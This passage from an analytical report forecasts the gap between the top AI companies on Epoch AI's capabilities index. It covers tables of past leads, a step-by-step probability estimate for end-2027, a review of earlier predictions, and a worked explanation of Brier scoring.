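Two improvements were much larger than the other 15, none of which exceeded 3.2 points. In September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning models raised the record by 6.6 points, with o1-mini slightly ahead of o1-preview. The full o1 added 6.0 points in December. Each improvement equaled between five and six months of progress at the current rate. GPT-6 Astra, which came after the table's last entries, was a third six-point improvement according to its launch score, but Epoch AI's September page on the model lists a score of 167, which would reduce the improvement to about four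 points.

From o1-mini to Fable 5, a new record came every 53 days on average, or about seven times a year. Seven 2-point improvements add up to 14 points a year, which matches the trend, so a typical new record is not evidence that a company is pulling away.

A new model's improvement over its company's previous best can be much larger or smaller than its lead over a rival's model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.2 points more than Google's previous best model but only 2.8 more than OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, because Google had been behind. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5 but 3.4 more than Anthropic's best model.

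Company announcements often mix comparisons with the company's previous model and comparisons with a rival's model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, beat its predecessor by 5.2 percentage points on the Agents' Last Exam test and beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5. By those figures, the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already about level with Fable 5.2 on that test.

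Even Astra and Fable 5.2 were not scored on the same set of tasks. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. A model that scores 50 per cent on 113 tasks could score from 46 to 54 per cent on all 122.

### The gap between the top two companies

We can measure the leading company's lead by taking the score of each company's best model to date and subtracting the second-highest from the highest. The table gives this lead on the first day of each quarter, using the September edition throughout.

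| Date | Leading company's best model | Best model from another company | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 4.0 |
| 1 January 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 7.5 |
| 1 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | o1 (OpenAI) | 2.0 |
| 1 July 2025 | o3-pro (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 1.7 |
| 1 October 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 3.1 |
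| 1 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 2.0 |
| 1 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 3.6 |
| 1 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 0.8 |

The daily gap from 12 September 2024 to 1 September 2026 had a median of 2.4 points and an average of 2.7. OpenAI led on 83 per cent of those days, Anthropic on 12 per cent and Google on 5 per cent.

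The gap was at least 5 points on 81 of the 719 days, or 11 per cent. Those days fell during three OpenAI leads, which followed the releases of o1-mini, o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro. None stayed at 5 points or more for longer than five weeks. The last lead also depends on the edition, as the imaginary bet showed.

On the other 89 per cent of days, the gap was smaller than the roughly 4.4 points needed to distinguish two models clearly, so the answer to a question about who leads will often depend on a difference too small for Epoch AI to measure reliably. This matters less for a question about the size of the gap, because a forecaster who predicts a 1-point gap will be nearly right whichever company is ahead.

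Gaps were larger before 2024. When GPT-4 came out, it was 16 points ahead of the best model from another company, partly because the table leaves out models released before 2023. By August 2023, Anthropic had reduced that gap to 5 points. A forecaster who includes this period should expect larger gaps, but only one company then had a model as good as GPT-4, and at least three now compete for the lead.

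### A forecast for the end of 2027

The table uses the same data to forecast an answer to the earlier question, tracking the chance that the gap will be at least 5 points. Several of the adjustments are judgements, and readers who disagree with one can replace it.

| Step | Chance of a gap of at least 5 points |
|---|---|
| Share of days, September 2024 to September 2026 | 11% |
| Allowing for GPT-6 Astra's lead | 15% |
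| Allowing for releases close together | 13% |
| Allowing for a possible twofold compute advantage | 18% |
| Allowing for a possible hold | 19% |

If GPT-6 Astra was 6 points ahead from 3 September until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the gap was at least 5 points on 19 per cent of days since September 2024. If Astra's lead was always below 5 points, the gap was that large on only 10 per cent of days. The forecast uses 15 per cent.

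**Release schedule.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released flagship models within ten days of each other in November 2026, and within about three weeks in late 2025. If they do so again in late 2027, all three will have recent models on 31 December 2027. A company that releases two months after its rival gains about 2.3 points from timing alone, while one that releases ten days after gains 0.4 points. Closely spaced releases should lower the forecast gap only slightly, because two of the three large leads began within a week of a rival's release.

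A twofold advantage in training compute gives a lead of 3.1 months at G = 15, or about 3.6 points. If the company with more compute is also ahead for other reasons, the total gap reaches 5 points when those reasons add at least 1.4 points, and past gaps were at least that large on 75 per cent of days. If the company is behind for other reasons, the total gap would almost never reach 5 points. Treating the two cases as equally likely gives a 37 per cent chance of a gap of at least 5 points.

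At present growth rates, Anthropic would have about 1.3 times OpenAI's compute by the end of 2027. A twofold advantage would require one company to build much faster or to put a larger share of its compute into training. The estimate is 13 per cent without a twofold advantage and 37 per cent with one. If the chance of such an advantage is 20 per cent, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 37, or about 18 per cent.

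Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that one of the top two companies is holding back a finished model for two months at the end of 2027. If it is the second company, the gap grows by about 2.3 points. An increase of that size would have brought the gap to at least 5 points on 45 per cent of past days. If it is the leader, the gap would have been that large on only 5 per cent of past days. The average of the two cases is 25 per cent, which raises the overall chance of a gap of at least 5 points to 19 per cent.

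The estimate is rounded up slightly to 20 per cent, nearly twice the original share of days, because automated research might let a leader pull away. The gap exceeded 7 points on 5 per cent of past days. Doubling that share gives 10 per cent, so 7 points is a reasonable upper limit for an 80 per cent interval. The lower limit should be about 0.4 points, since the top companies are often close and a new edition can shift a gap by a point or more.

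The forecast is therefore a gap of 2.5 points, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.4 to 7. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about two months of frontier progress, and the interval runs from less than two weeks to six months.

The forecaster can be more precise about the gap than about the frontier itself, because much of the uncertainty about the frontier affects all the leading companies equally and so cancels out of the gap. For 1 January 2027, a year earlier, the 90 per cent interval for the next record on Epoch AI's trend already runs from 166 to 176.

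### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Extending the trend has worked well so far. The line fitted to Epoch AI's data from 1 September gave a 90 per cent interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for a record set on 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Both published scores for Astra fall inside that interval. This was an easy test, because the forecast reached only two days past the data and the interval was wide.

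Forecasts about particular companies have been less accurate. Musk missed his date for Grok 5, and OpenAI lost the ECI lead two months after its compute memo. Losing the lead does not refute the memo, which made a claim about compute rather than capability. But an investor who treated compute and capability as the same would have been wrong.

The State of AI Report lists a prediction that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning tests. DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 on three, including a mathematics competition where it scored 79.8 per cent and o1 scored 79.2. But R1 is 3 points behind o1 on the ECI, so o1 was probably the more capable model overall, even though the prediction came true as written.

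The predicted Chinese lead had not happened by July 2026, when the page described the remaining gap as "roughly one release cycle". By the end of that month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap on the ECI to 5.2 points. To take the lead, a Chinese model would have needed to beat the Chinese record by more than 5 points, and the largest such improvement in 2026 was 3.8 points. But DeepSeek-R1 had improved on the record by 6.6 points in January 2025, so a single release could have been enough. Astra then widened the gap, and in mid-November the top three companies on Artificial Analysis's index were still American.

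FutureSearch's pick of Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026 is still unresolved. Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's index in mid-November, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards. The leader at the start of the forecast was also disputable. FutureSearch called Claude Opus 4.5 the likely best model overall and described OpenAI as trailing outside mathematics, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5 on the ECI.

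FutureSearch also ranked xAI second in compute and Anthropic last, and thought xAI's Colossus data centre might let it overtake Google in training large models. By May 2026, SpaceX was renting Colossus capacity to Anthropic. The ranking was based on who owned the chips and did not account for an owner renting them to a rival.

### Scoring with the Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

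Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Lower is better.

For example, suppose three people had forecast whether the gap would be at least 5 points on each of the eight quarterly dates in the company table. The gap was that large on one date, 1 January 2025.

| Forecast for every date | Score for the one "yes" | Score for each "no" | Average of all eight |
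|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.110 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.185 |

The person who always said 10 per cent did best, even though the person who said 0 per cent was exactly right seven times out of eight, because squaring the errors heavily penalises a forecast that is certain and wrong. A forecaster who claims special insight into the companies should beat a score of about 0.11, which is what someone who knew only how often large gaps occur would get here.

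FutureSearch's forecast of a 10 per cent chance of a step change by 15 January 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.01 if no model qualifies and 0.81 if one does. FutureSearch gave no probability for its choice of Anthropic, so that choice cannot be given a meaningful Brier score. The forecast of a 20 per cent chance of a gap of at least 5 points at the end of 2027 will score 0.04 if the gap is smaller and 0.64 otherwise. One result is weak evidence of whether 20 per cent was reasonable, so a forecaster should ask the same question for every quarter until the end of 2027 and average the scores.
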